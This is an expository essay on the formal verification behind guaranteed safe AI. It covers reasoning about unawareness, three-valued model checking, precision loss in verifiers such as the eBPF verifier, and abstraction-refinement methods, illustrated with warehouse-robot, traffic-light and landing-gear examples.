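The forgotten door and the unnamed fire exit are failures of imagination, which economists and computer scientists have studied under the name *unawareness*. Schipper's survey of the field, *Awareness* (2014), describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A modeller who wonders whether forklifts use the shortcut lacks information, while one who has never thought of forklifts is unaware of them.

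In standard logics of knowledge, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Fagin and Halpern added a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. An agent then *explicitly* knows a sentence if it knows the sentence in the standard sense and the sentence is on its list. Under the usual assumptions, being aware of a sentence means being aware of every basic proposition in it. An agent therefore cannot explicitly know that it is unaware of fire exits, because it would have to be aware of fire exits to be aware of that sentence.

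People do know, however, that they have missed something. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) gives the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help the patient, but could not name one. To express this, the paper allows sentences of the form "there is some x". The doctor explicitly knows that there is some sentence the doctor is unaware of, but this does not imply that there is a particular sentence the doctor knows to be one of these.

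With the extra expressive power, no algorithm can decide for every sentence of the logic whether it is valid. Halpern and Rêgo (2009) explain in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* that the earlier logic also could not represent an agent that was unsure whether it was aware of everything. The agent had the same list in every world it considered possible, and all those worlds used the same language. The list therefore covered the language in all of them or in none, so the agent always knew whether it was aware of everything.

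Their solution was to give each world its own language. In the warehouse example, one possible world has a language with only "clear" and "delivered", and another also has "exit free". The modeller is aware of "clear" and "delivered" in both worlds, but only in the first is that everything there is to be aware of, so the modeller can be unsure whether anything is missing. Sentences about exits are undefined in the first world. This fits the fire-exit case better than a third truth value does, because ⊥ can be assigned only to a proposition that somebody has written down.

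Knowing that "there may be something nobody has thought of" is of little use to a verifier. This is true of every warehouse, so a verifier that lowered its verdict because of it would never approve anything. The suspicion is useful only if it includes where something might be missing.

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) describes games in which a player may believe that an opponent has a move available at a certain point without being able to describe that move. The player's own model of the game then includes a "virtual" move at that point. In the paper's example, one side in a war suspects that the other has a technology the first side cannot conceive of, and this may encourage the first side to make peace overtures.

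A virtual move resembles a transition to s⊥, except that the player then writes down the payoffs it expects, much as a chess program stops searching and scores the position. The player has to choose a move, so a guess is better than nothing. s⊥ contains no such guesses, which a verifier would treat as facts about the world.

#### How long to look

The natural response to a possible omission is to search for what is missing, and a search that finds nothing might justify leaving a transition out. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) worked out when searching succeeds. (Halpern also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper.) Their model starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which an agent chooses actions, chance determines the next state and each step earns a reward. In their version, the agent is aware of only some of the available actions, but it also has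 a special action, "explore", which may reveal a new one. An agent that does not suspect that anything is missing has no reason to explore.

The result depends on D(j, t), the probability that the t-th attempt to explore a state succeeds when the earlier attempts have failed and j actions remain undiscovered. In one example there is a single state, the agent knows one action, and it knows that exactly one better action exists. It even knows the reward for that action. The chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)², which is a quarter on the first attempt, a ninth on the second, and so on. The probability of still not having found it after t attempts is

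(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The chance that the agent has still not found the action is 75 per cent after one attempt, about 55 per cent after ten, and about 50.5 per cent after a hundred. It never falls to 50 per cent, so the agent's chance of finding an action that it knows is there stays below even, however long it explores.

Whether an algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour generally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … If every term is below one and the sum is finite, no algorithm can, apart from some special cases with only one state. If the sum is infinite, some algorithm can, and the time it needs depends on how fast the sum grows. Random search through a finite set of possibilities has a constant chance of success, so the sum grows steadily and learning takes only polynomial time. If the sum grows very slowly, like the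 logarithm of a logarithm, learning can take exponential time. In that case, Halpern and colleagues advise robot designers to have engineers supply the actions by hand. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2016) later applied the framework to a humanoid robot learning to walk.

The algorithm also stops exploring a state once the discovery probabilities add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. It then treats the state as having no more actions to find. With four states, δ = 0.05 and a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, it stops after 577 attempts, and the chance of having missed an action in that state is about 0.3 per cent.

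Inspectors looking for extra doors could use the same arithmetic. If each inspection had at least a 1 per cent chance of revealing any remaining door, 577 fruitless inspections would be decent grounds for concluding that there were none. The difficulty is justifying the 1 per cent. Halpern and colleagues treat this probability, D, as the agent's own subjective probability and as part of the input. Someone might defend a figure for doors in a building, but there is no obvious way to estimate how likely the next hour of thought is to reveal a kind of harm that nobody has conceived of.

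### The objection from incompleteness

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that no model of the physical world can be complete enough for its proofs to matter. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of the original proposal, quotes several versions of this argument. Andrew Dickson writes that any guarantees will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. In one of Dickson's examples, the Perseverance Mars lander, formal verification showed that the software was free of certain design errors, but did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Tom Dietterich argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty.

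Biology provides the hardest cases. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving whether biological material is harmful would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. About 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is still unknown. Researchers recently found some that assembles itself into structures in the gut, but they have no clear idea what it does there.

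The essay has a good answer to the part of this objection that concerns precision. A model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature or needing complete measurements of the starting conditions. Partial models take this further, since a label of ⊥ makes no claim.

The essay's answer to the other part, which concerns omissions, is less convincing. It relies on a model that soundly overapproximates the world, and whether anyone can build one is the point in dispute. In its own example, the essay suggests that scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans without simulating a body. They would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This conservative check would also reject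 some useful gene therapies. But the guarantee holds only if the list of surface proteins is complete, and an unlisted protein is an omission like the forgotten door. The specification also covers only human infection, so a virus that cannot enter human cells might still destroy crops.

The essay replies to Dietterich that a specification can list the parts of the state space that the system may enter and the parts it may not, without capturing safety as a whole. A list of permitted states excludes anything unforeseen by default, but only if the model can tell the states apart. For example, "waiting at the delivery point" would be on any list of permitted states, and the model has no separate state for waiting there in front of a fire exit.

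Dalrymple and colleagues reply more broadly that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and that a world model at least states them. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This is persuasive as a comparison with testing, because developers who rely on tests usually leave their assumptions unwritten. In a partial model, a reviewer can find a large share of the assumptions by looking for states without a transition to s⊥ and asking why they lack one.

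The reply does not show that a proof about a physical system deserves much confidence. All methods may depend on assumptions that could fail, but a tester who reports "we found no failures" claims less than an engineer who reports a proof.

A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. A sound model is easy to build, since a transition to s⊥ from every state is enough, but such a model is vacuous. The practical dispute is over how many of those transitions anyone can justify removing. The same reader called monitoring a system during operation an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems unfair, because the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can sometimes detect that the condition has failed.

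A model can be useful without supporting a safety proof. The essay cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was hard to model, so the engineers represented it with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most human players. The essay acknowledges that the springs came without a certified bound on their error. Without that bound, a safety proof based on the simulation would lack its main premise.

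The two sides disagree less about where the approach can work than their exchange suggests. The essay recommends it for domains that scientists understand well and where small causes do not have chaotic effects, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. It describes software as particularly promising, since the code itself justifies leaving many transitions out of the model. It also proposes using narrow AI systems to generate surprising consequences of a draft specification, so that people can notice harms they left out.

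## Why "unknown" is returned when the answer is settled

*Precision loss* occurs when a verifier returns "unknown" although every completion of the model, or the concrete system behind it, gives the same definite answer. This can happen even if the modeller has marked every gap correctly, either because Kleene's tables don't account for connections between unknown values or because a small model merges situations that differ.

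### One unknown counted twice

The simplest example comes from Bruns and Godefroid. Their model has one state, which leads back to itself, and a proposition p with the value ⊥. "Not p" is then also ⊥, so "p or not p" is the maximum of ⊥ and ⊥, which is ⊥. But p is either true or false in any completion, so "p or not p" is always true.

The table for "or" uses only the truth values of its two inputs. It therefore treats "p or not p" like "p or r", where p and r are unrelated unknowns that could both be false. Nobody would write "p or not p" as a safety requirement, but the problem also affects formulas that are not trivially true. If q is true in the same state, "q and (p or not p)" is ⊥, although it is true in every completion.

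A sensible warehouse rule can have the same flaw. Suppose the rule for a shortcut is that either a forklift is present and the robot is slow (at or below walking pace), or no forklift is present and the robot is within the building's higher speed limit. Nobody knows whether a forklift is there, but a mechanical governor keeps the robot at walking pace, so it obeys the rule either way. The verifier gives "forklift and slow" the minimum of ⊥ and true, which is ⊥, and "no forklift and within the limit" also gets ⊥. The maximum of the two is ⊥, so the verdict is "unknown".

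The verdict also depends on how somebody words the rule. In ordinary logic, the rule is equivalent to "if a forklift is present, the robot is slow, and if none is present, it is within the limit". Both halves of this version are true for the governed robot, so the verdict is true. But the new wording does worse on a robot that exceeds even the building's limit and so breaks the rule in every case:

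| Wording of the rule | Robot with a governor | Robot over the building's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two permitted situations | ⊥ | false |
| Two "if" statements | true | ⊥ |
| Two permitted situations, or "slow and within the limit" | true | false |

The addition in the last row is redundant in ordinary logic, because a robot that meets both limits is already in one of the permitted situations. It helps here because it does not depend on the forklift, so its value is known for both robots.

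### Asking about every completion

Bruns and Godefroid proposed a stricter reading of the third value, called the *thorough semantics*. A formula is true if every completion of the model satisfies it and false if every completion violates it. It is ⊥ only if some completion satisfies it and another violates it.

A completion here is any two-valued model at least as complete as the partial one. It may have more states, so trying true and false for each unknown label does not cover every completion. In the one-state model, let p mean "a forklift is present", and take the claim that a forklift is either always present or never present. The claim holds whether the modeller sets p to true or false. But it fails in another completion, which alternates between a state with a forklift and a state without one. The thorough verdict is ⊥, which is correct because the completions disagree.

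A verifier can't list every completion of a partial model, because there is no limit to a completion's size. It has to solve the *generalized model checking* problem instead, which is to decide whether a partial model has a completion that satisfies a given formula. If it has none, the thorough verdict is false. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether some completion violates the formula. The verdict is ⊥ if one does and true if none does.

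If the model has no gaps, generalized model checking is ordinary model checking. If the model consists only of s⊥, every two-valued model is a completion, so the question becomes whether some two-valued model satisfies the formula. This is the *satisfiability* problem, and generalized model checking is therefore always at least as hard.

*LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* (Godefroid and Piterman, 2009) gives a program for which the extra work is useful. The program starts with x = 1 and y = 0, sets x to 2f(x) and y to f(y), then resets x to 1 and y to 0. Here f is an unknown function on whole numbers. The requirement is that y is odd at some point and that, at every point, x is odd or y is even.

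| Point in the program | "x is odd" | "y is odd" |
|---|---|---|
| start | true | false |
| middle | false | ⊥ |
| end | true | false |

Kleene's tables give ⊥ for both halves of the requirement, and so for the whole. But the thorough verdict is false whatever f does. If y is odd in the middle, the second half fails because x is even there. If y is even in the middle, it is never odd, so the first half fails. A tool that returned "unknown" would go on to analyse the code of f, if it had the code, even though nothing it found could change the answer.

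A true or false result from Kleene's tables holds in every completion, so this quick check never contradicts the thorough one. Its only possible error is to return "unknown" when the answer is settled.

### The price of a thorough verdict

The cost of generalized model checking depends on the logic in which somebody writes the requirement:

| Logic | Difficulty as the formula grows |
|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("and", "or", "not") | NP-complete |
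| Modal logic (adds "in every next state") | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |

All known methods for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time, and for 2EXPTIME-complete problems the exponent grows exponentially. Each problem in the first three rows is as hard as satisfiability in the same logic.

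These figures matter less in practice because requirements tend to be short and models large. For CTL, the time a thorough check takes grows with the square of the number of states, so doubling the model makes it take about four times as long. The time for an ordinary check grows only in proportion to the number of states.

The LTL entry is a corrected result. Bruns and Godefroid had reported that the problem was EXPTIME-complete, with time quadratic in the size of the model. Godefroid and Piterman showed that it is 2EXPTIME-complete and that the time is polynomial in the size of the model, with a degree that depends on the formula. The original proof used an *automaton*, a machine that reads a path state by state and accepts it if the formula holds. This automaton guesses what will happen later on the path. In a model, the path may branch after the guess, and the branches may need different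 guesses, so the procedure could miss a completion that exists. An automaton that never guesses avoids this error, but its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The problem is so hard because designing a controller is a special case of it. Suppose the known labels are inputs from the environment, any of which can come next, and the unknown labels are a controller's outputs. Each completion then fixes an output for every history of inputs, so it is a strategy for the controller. Deciding whether some completion satisfies the formula therefore means deciding whether any controller can satisfy it.

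Godefroid and Piterman also studied a version that requires less computation because it compares models only by their separate paths. It is EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory instead of doubly exponential time), but it can give a different answer. In their example, p is unknown in the first state, and the next state is either one where p is true or one where p is false. The formula requires p to have the same value in the first two states of every path. Each path can satisfy this if p's initial value is chosen separately for that path, but no single value works for both. For a world model, I think the version that requires a single value is right, because a forklift is either at the depot or not before the robot picks a route.

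### Requirements that need no thorough check

For many requirements, the faster check is as precise as the thorough one. Godefroid and Huth (2005), in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking*, call such formulas *self-minimizing*. Their quick test first pushes every "not" inwards, as for the two ordinary checks. If no proposition then appears both with and without "not", the formula is self-minimizing.

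This works because the pessimistic copy of a model is unrealistic only in making an unknown proposition and its opposite both false. If the formula uses only one of the two, that impossible combination doesn't affect the result, and the pessimistic and optimistic copies are each equivalent to a genuine completion. When the formula fails on the pessimistic copy and passes on the optimistic one, one completion violates it and another satisfies it, so the answer is unsettled.

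"Always clear" passes the test, so the "unknown" for the robot that may use the unobserved shortcut came from missing information, not from a weakness in Kleene's tables. Godefroid and Huth list other common forms that pass, such as "after q, p never happens" and "every p is eventually followed by q". The forklift rule fails because it mentions the forklift both positively and negatively. But a formula can fail the test without losing precision. For example, "q₁ exactly when q₂" mentions each proposition both positively and negatively and is still self-minimizing.

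A formula that loses precision may have a *semantic minimization*, a replacement formula for which the faster check gives the same verdict as the thorough one. The last wording of the forklift rule is an example. Every formula of propositional or modal logic has such a replacement, but it can be much longer than the original. Some CTL and LTL formulas have none within their own logic.

The repair seems to be easy for requirements that people actually write. Antonik and Huth (2006), in *Efficient Patterns for Model Checking Partial State Spaces in CTL & LTL*, checked popular patterns from a community repository of specifications. Many were already precise. Each of the others lost precision because a single proposition appeared both positively and negatively, and could be replaced by a precise formula in the same logic with only linear growth in length.

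Nejati, Gheorghiu and Chechik, in *Thorough Checking Revisited*, combine these results into a procedure that spends effort only where it may help:

1. Run the cheap check. If the verdict is true or false, return it.
2. If the formula passes a test for self-minimization, return "unknown".
3. Otherwise compute the semantic minimization and run the cheap check on that.

The third step can make the formula exponentially longer, but this should rarely be a problem for a verifier that uses standard patterns. It is more likely to be a problem when a specification combines many conditional rules like the one about forklifts.

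### Merging states that differ

Most real systems have too many states for a verifier to visit, so the verifier checks an abstraction. A map γ sends each abstract state to the set of concrete states it covers. A proposition may be labelled true in an abstract state only if it is true in every concrete state covered, and false only if it is false in every one. If its value differs among those states, the label must be ⊥ (unknown).

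Suppose staff know that the corridor is always clear and that collisions happen in the loading bay. The robot uses only the corridor, so it is safe. To save space, a modeller merges the corridor and the bay into one abstract state called "passage". "Clear" is true in the corridor and false in the bay, so it is ⊥ in the passage. "Always clear" is then the minimum of true, ⊥ and true, which is ⊥. The verdict is "unknown", even though the staff know all the relevant facts.

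The thorough semantics would also return "unknown" here. That verdict is correct for the merged model, because the passage is clear in one of its completions and not in another. The detailed model contains the missing fact, but the verifier can recover it only with a finer abstraction.

#### What makes an abstraction sound

Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for a sound abstraction in a footnote:

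f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Here f gives the concrete system's probability distribution over next states, and g does the same for the abstract model. The relation a links each concrete state to the abstract states that cover it, so it is γ read in the other direction. Compositions with ∘ are read from left to right. The left side means "take a real step, then abstract", the right side means "abstract, then take a step in the abstract model", and ⪯ means that the right side covers everything on the left.

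Leaving probabilities aside, the condition applies to single steps. If a concrete state s can move to s′, every abstract state that covers s must be able to move to an abstract state that covers s′. The merged warehouse satisfies this condition. The robot moves from the depot to the corridor, and the abstract depot leads to the passage, which covers the corridor.

This condition requires a sound abstraction to include every step the underlying system can take, but lets it add steps the system can't take, so the abstraction is an overapproximation. If a property holds on all runs of the abstraction, it also holds on all runs of the system, as *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes for abstractions without probabilities. However, a violation found in the abstraction may be spurious, because it may depend on one of the added steps.

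The condition also compares the abstraction only with f, which is usually a model itself. If f omits the warehouse's second door, a sound abstraction of f omits it too.

#### Three-valued bit vectors

Computers store states as strings of bits, and a simple way to merge several states is to let some bits be unknown. In a *three-valued bit vector*, each position is 0, 1 or X, where X means "0 or 1". For example, "0X1" covers 001 and 011 (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024, *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*). A vector with k Xs covers 2ᵏ states.

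Their main example is a controller for an aircraft's landing gear, based on a bug they found in a real program. Its state has three bits, and the first is 0 if the gear is extended and 1 if it is retracted. Merging the states 010 and 110 gives "X10", in which the gear's position is unknown even though it was known in both original states.

Merging can also hide links between bits:

| States to merge | Smallest vector that covers them | States covered | What the vector no longer records |
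|---|---|---|---|
| 010 and 110 | X10 | 2 | the value of the first bit |
| 000 and 011 | 0XX | 4 | that the last two bits are equal |
| 001 and 110 | XXX | 8 | that the first two bits are equal and the last one differs |

The second row replaces two bits that always agree with two independent Xs. This loses the connection between them, as evaluating "p or not p" does, but here the loss happens when the modeller builds the model, before anyone evaluates a formula.

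Merging states also loses information about transitions. Suppose the modeller merges the four states in which the gear is extended into "0XX", and the other four into "1XX". From 011 the controller can only go to 111, where the gear is retracted, while from 010 it can stay in 010. "0XX" therefore has a may-transition to itself and another to "1XX". Neither is a must-transition, because a must-transition requires every covered state to make the step. The verifier therefore cannot prove that "0XX" has a next state, although every state of the controller has one.

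### What refusals cost a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Precision loss cannot introduce a false claim into a safety case, because it only replaces definite verdicts with "unknown". But it does cause a verifier that requires proof to reject some safe systems and actions.

The Linux kernel, for example, lets developers load small programs called eBPF programs while it is running, but only if a built-in verifier first proves them safe. For each value in a program, the verifier tracks its range and, as in a three-valued bit vector, which of its bits are known. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps only the lowest two bits of a number and uses the result to pick one of four bytes. The result is always between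 0 and 3, so the program is safe. The verifier would still reject it if its arithmetic were so coarse that it could only narrow the result to between 0 and 8.

Hao Sun gives a subtler case in a proposed change to the kernel, *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (2025). A program copies the sign bit of a random number into all 32 bits of a register, so the register holds either all zeros or all ones. As a bit vector, the register is 32 Xs, which cover more than four billion values. The verifier also tracks the value's range, which is still 0 or −1, but it loses this precision at the next instruction, which clears some of the bits. The value can now only be 0 or −134. The program then tests for −136, which the verifier can't rule out, so it follows a branch that no run can take, finds a faulty instruction there and rejects the program. Verifiers for neural networks lose precision in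 a similar way when they treat linked quantities as independent.

Sun tested 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. When an outside solver supplied the missing proofs, the verifier accepted 403 (79 per cent), so at least that many were already safe by the verifier's own standard. The collection is meant to illustrate wrongful rejections, so the figure does not measure how common they are overall.

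Developers whose programs are rejected also struggle to find out what went wrong. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that the error message shows where verification stopped, which may not be where the program lost the proof it needed. An operator who receives a bare "unknown" about a warehouse has a similar problem. If nobody has observed the shortcut, somebody should inspect it. If the modeller has merged the corridor with the bay, an inspection would only confirm what staff already know. For the governed robot, looking for forklifts would turn the verdict to "true" whatever the inspector found, so rewording the rule would take less work.

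Attempts to make a verifier more precise can make it unsound, which is far worse than being imprecise. Shachnai and colleagues show this with the bitwise "and" of two numbers, one between 142 and 145 and the other between 13 and 15. A programmer who combined only the ends of the ranges would get results from 1 to 14, but 0 and 15 are also possible. A verifier that excluded them could approve an unsafe program. Mistakes in the eBPF verifier's reasoning have led to many security vulnerabilities.

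Frequent refusals also put pressure on the people who maintain the model to edit it. An engineer who is sure that the robot is safe, and tired of "unknown", can get a proof by changing the ⊥ in the passage to "true". The robot is safe as long as it uses only the corridor. But if someone later lets it into the loading bay, the verifier will approve that too, because the edited model no longer marks the missing detail.

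## How a coarse model is refined until the answer is definite

If a check returns "unknown" because a modeller merged the corridor and the loading bay into one state, the "passage", an engineer can split that state in two to restore the lost detail instead of inventing a fact to get a proof. Refinement automates this repair. A tool starts with a very coarse abstraction, finds the merged state responsible for an inconclusive answer, splits it and checks again. If all goes well, it reaches a definite verdict while the model is still much smaller than the system.

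### Splitting after a false alarm

The most widely used method is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR). It uses ordinary two-valued models that overapproximate the system, so its proofs are reliable but its counterexamples may be spurious.

Grumberg's *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* gives the example of an American traffic light with the states red, green and yellow. The requirement is that the light always turns red again. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" leads to itself. The verifier therefore reports a path on which the light turns from red to "go" and stays there, which the real light can't do.

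To find out whether a counterexample is real, the tool replays it on the concrete system:

1. Take the concrete starting states that the first abstract state on the path covers.
2. Find all their successors and keep the ones that the next abstract state covers. Repeat this along the path.
3. If any concrete states are left at the end, the counterexample is real. If none are left, it is spurious, and the last abstract state that still had some is the one to split.

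Another of Grumberg's examples has twelve concrete states, which the abstraction puts into four groups of three. The verifier reports a path through all four groups. Replaying that path on the concrete states reaches 1, 2 and 3 in the first group, 4, 5 and 6 in the second, but only 9 in the third. State 9 has no transition into the fourth group, so the abstract transition between the last two groups must come from 7 or 8, which the replay never reaches. Separating 9 from the state that has the transition removes the false path.

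Replaying the counterexample requires computation on the concrete system, which the abstraction was supposed to avoid. Grumberg points out that this usually takes less computation than checking the whole system, since it involves only the part that the counterexample passes through.

### Requirements about recovery

Many safety requirements are met if nothing bad happens on any path, and CEGAR suits these well. But it can't handle a requirement such as "from every reachable state, recovery remains possible", which is written AG EF recovered in temporal logic. EF φ means that some path leads to a state where φ holds.

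One reason is that an overapproximation may contain an escape route that the real system lacks, like the robot's route to its refuge through a door that might be locked.

CEGAR also needs a counterexample that it can replay, but a single path can't show that recovery is impossible. The evidence is a path to some state, together with the fact that *no* path from that state leads to recovery. Shoham (2009), in *Abstraction-Refinement and Modularity in µ-Calculus Model Checking*, makes the more general point that it is less clear what a counterexample is when a requirement combines "on all paths" with "on some path".

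A three-valued abstraction deals with both problems by using may-transitions, which at least one of the merged concrete states can make, and must-transitions, which all of them can make. The verifier follows may-transitions to collect every state the system might reach. It then uses only must-transitions to check that recovery is possible from each, so it doesn't rely on a recovery path that the real system lacks. If recovery is possible from all of them, the requirement is true of the real system. The requirement is false if must-transitions lead to a state from which recovery is impossible even with may-transitions. Otherwise the verdict is unknown, and the tool refines the model.

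### The three-valued loop

*Three-valued abstraction refinement* starts from an unknown verdict instead of a counterexample:

1. Check the requirement on the abstraction and stop if the verdict is true or false.
2. If it is unknown, look for the reason. The requirement has the value ⊥ at the starting state because some part of it has the value ⊥ there or in a next state. Follow these parts until the trail ends at an unknown label or at a may-transition that is not a must-transition.
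3. Split the abstract state where the trail ends, so that this particular cause disappears.
4. Work out the labels and transitions of the new states from the concrete system, and return to step 1.

In the merged warehouse, the tool traces the ⊥ for "always clear" at the depot to the label "clear", which is ⊥ in the passage. It splits the passage into the corridor, which contains the concrete states where "clear" is true, and the loading bay, which contains those where it is false. It then recalculates the transitions and finds that the depot leads only to the corridor. The reachable states are now the depot, the corridor and the delivery point, and "clear" is true in all three.

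*Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) uses the same kind of loop before automatically correcting faulty models. Its running example is a door that opens after somebody enters a three-digit code. The first abstraction has two states, "open" and "not open". Suppose the requirement is that a single action can open the door from any state. Only some of the concrete states in "not open" are one step away from opening, so the transition to "open" is a may-transition and the verdict is unknown. The tool therefore splits "not open" into the states that have such a step and the states that don't. The door is in the second group before anyone has entered a digit, and that group has no transition to "open", so the requirement is false.

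Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues warn that this kind of splitting may not converge on a definite verdict. If the concrete system is finite, repeated splitting will eventually recover the whole system, but at that point the abstraction no longer saves any work.

### A finer model can lose a verdict

A refinement is *monotonic* if the finer model always settles every question that the coarser one settled. Shoham shows with a short program that splitting states in a model with must-transitions is not monotonic, though one would expect it to be.

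The program starts with a positive whole number x. It adds 1 to x if x is greater than 5 and adds 2 otherwise. It then loops forever, setting x to −1 whenever x is odd and adding 1 whenever x is even. The requirement is that x can eventually become zero or negative. The program satisfies it because an odd x becomes −1 at once, and a positive even x becomes odd after one step.

The first abstraction records only where the program is and whether x is positive. It has a must-transition from the starting state to "in the loop, x positive", because x stays positive during the first step whatever its initial value. The statement "x is positive in some next state" is therefore true at the start. Whether the requirement holds is unknown, because some positive values of x lead directly to −1 and others don't.

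The obvious refinement is to record whether x is odd as well. The states "in the loop, x positive and odd" and "in the loop, x positive and even" are now separate, and it becomes clear that both lead to −1. But the must-transition from the start has disappeared:

| x at the start | x after the first step | State in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | odd |
| 7 | 8 | even |
| 4 | 6 | even |
| 8 | 9 | odd |

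Some odd starting values lead to the odd state and others to the even one, and the same is true of even starting values. A must-transition requires every concrete state in the start to lead to the same target, so neither start has a must-transition to the odd or even state. "x is positive in some next state" was true in the old model but is unknown in the new one. The requirement is still unknown, even though the new model contains every fact needed to prove it.

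An earlier remedy was to keep the old, unsplit states in the model beside the new ones. This preserves the must-transition to the old state "in the loop, x positive" and so restores the lost verdict. However, only the new states record that x will reach −1, and no must-transition leads to them from the start, so the two parts of the proof remain unconnected.

#### Transitions to sets of states

Shoham's repair, developed in a thesis that Grumberg supervised, is to let a must-transition lead to a *set* of abstract states. Such a transition from a state s to a set A means that every concrete state in s can move to a concrete state in some member of A. Different concrete states may end up in different members. The rules for next states change to match:

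- "φ in some next state" is true if a must-transition leads to a set in which φ is true in every member.
- "φ in every next state" is false if a must-transition leads to a set in which φ is false in every member.

In the example, each starting state now has a must-transition to the set containing the odd state and the even state. Since x reaches −1 from both of those states, the verifier can prove the requirement.

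This also gives the merged landing-gear state 0XX the provable next state it lacked. Every successor of its concrete states is in 0XX or 1XX, so the tool can add a must-transition from 0XX to the set {0XX, 1XX}.

A model with n abstract states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so computing every possible transition of this kind could take exponential time. Shoham avoids much of this computation by reusing transitions from the previous model. When the tool splits some states, it takes each old must-transition and replaces the members of its target set with the parts they were split into. It then drops the parts that the new starting state has no may-transition to. The result is still a valid must-transition, so the tool doesn't have to recompute anything from the concrete system. Shoham proves that every definite answer in one model stays the same in the next, and that all of these answers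 hold in the concrete system.

### Splitting inputs instead of states

Onderka and Ratschan, who introduced the landing-gear example, avoid the problem by never splitting states directly. Their method applies to systems whose next state is a fixed function of the current state and an input, such as a sensor reading or a button press. Digital hardware and most control programs fit this description.

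The tool runs this function on three-valued bit vectors, in which X stands for "0 or 1". At first it leaves an input bit as X, which usually makes any bit of the next state that depends on it X as well. If this makes the verdict unknown, the tool splits the input bit at that one place by running the function once with 0 and once with 1, so the single transition becomes two. New abstract states appear only as results of these calculations.

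Every transition produced this way definitely exists, because whatever concrete state the system is in, at least one input from the chosen group leads to a state that the target covers. The model therefore needs no separate may-transitions. It is a partial Kripke structure, which a verifier can evaluate with two ordinary checks.

#### The landing gear

The following controller keeps Onderka and Ratschan's three-bit state, with simple rules made up for illustration. The first bit is 0 if the gear is extended and 1 if it is retracted. The second records whether the landing lights are on, and nothing changes it. The third is the command to the gear, where 1 means "retract". The only input is the pilot's lever. At every step:

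- The gear moves to the position that the third bit commands, so the new first bit equals the old third bit.
- The third bit becomes 1 if the lever is at "retract", and otherwise keeps its value.

The controller starts in 010, and the requirement is that the pilot can always get the gear down again: AG EF extended.

The tool starts with the coarsest possible model, which treats every bit as unknown, including those of the starting state. It then keeps a bit's value or splits an input only where the unknown verdict depends on it.

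| Model | Transitions | Why the verdict is unknown | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | XXX → XXX | the position of the gear at the start is missing | keep the first bit of the starting state |
| 2 | 0XX → XXX, XXX → XXX | the position after one step depends on the third bit at the start | keep the third bit too, and the first bit after one step |
| 3 | 0X0 → 0XX, 0XX → XXX, XXX → XXX | the position after two steps depends on the lever at the start | split the lever at 0X0, and keep the gear and command bits that result |
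| 4 | 0X0 → 0X0, 0X0 → 0X1, 0X1 → 1X1, 1X1 → 1X1 | the verdict is false | none |

The first model has one state, which is the same as s⊥, so every requirement that depends on the gear is ⊥ there. In the fourth model, the gear is retracted in state 1X1, which leads only to itself. "Extended" is therefore false in every state reachable from 1X1, so EF extended is false in 1X1 and AG EF extended is false at the start.

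The fault is in the rule for the third bit. Moving the lever to "retract" sets the bit, but moving the lever back does not clear it. One pull of the lever takes the controller from 010 to 011 and then to 111, and the gear stays up permanently. If the programmer corrects the rule so that the third bit copies the lever at every step, the refined model has four states (0X0, 0X1, 1X0 and 1X1). From each state, some lever movement brings the gear down, so the verdict is true.

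The tool reaches both verdicts without using the second bit. If the controller stored twenty unrelated switches instead of one unchanging bit for the lights, the faulty version would have about three million reachable states, but the tool could still find the fault with the same three abstract states.

A verdict of "true" on this requirement means only that some sequence of inputs leads to recovery. If one of those inputs were a stuck sensor, a pilot might be unable to bring about that sequence.

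#### What the proofs guarantee

Onderka and Ratschan prove that their framework is sound, monotone and complete under certain conditions. The completeness order from Bruns and Godefroid's theorem helps to explain those conditions.

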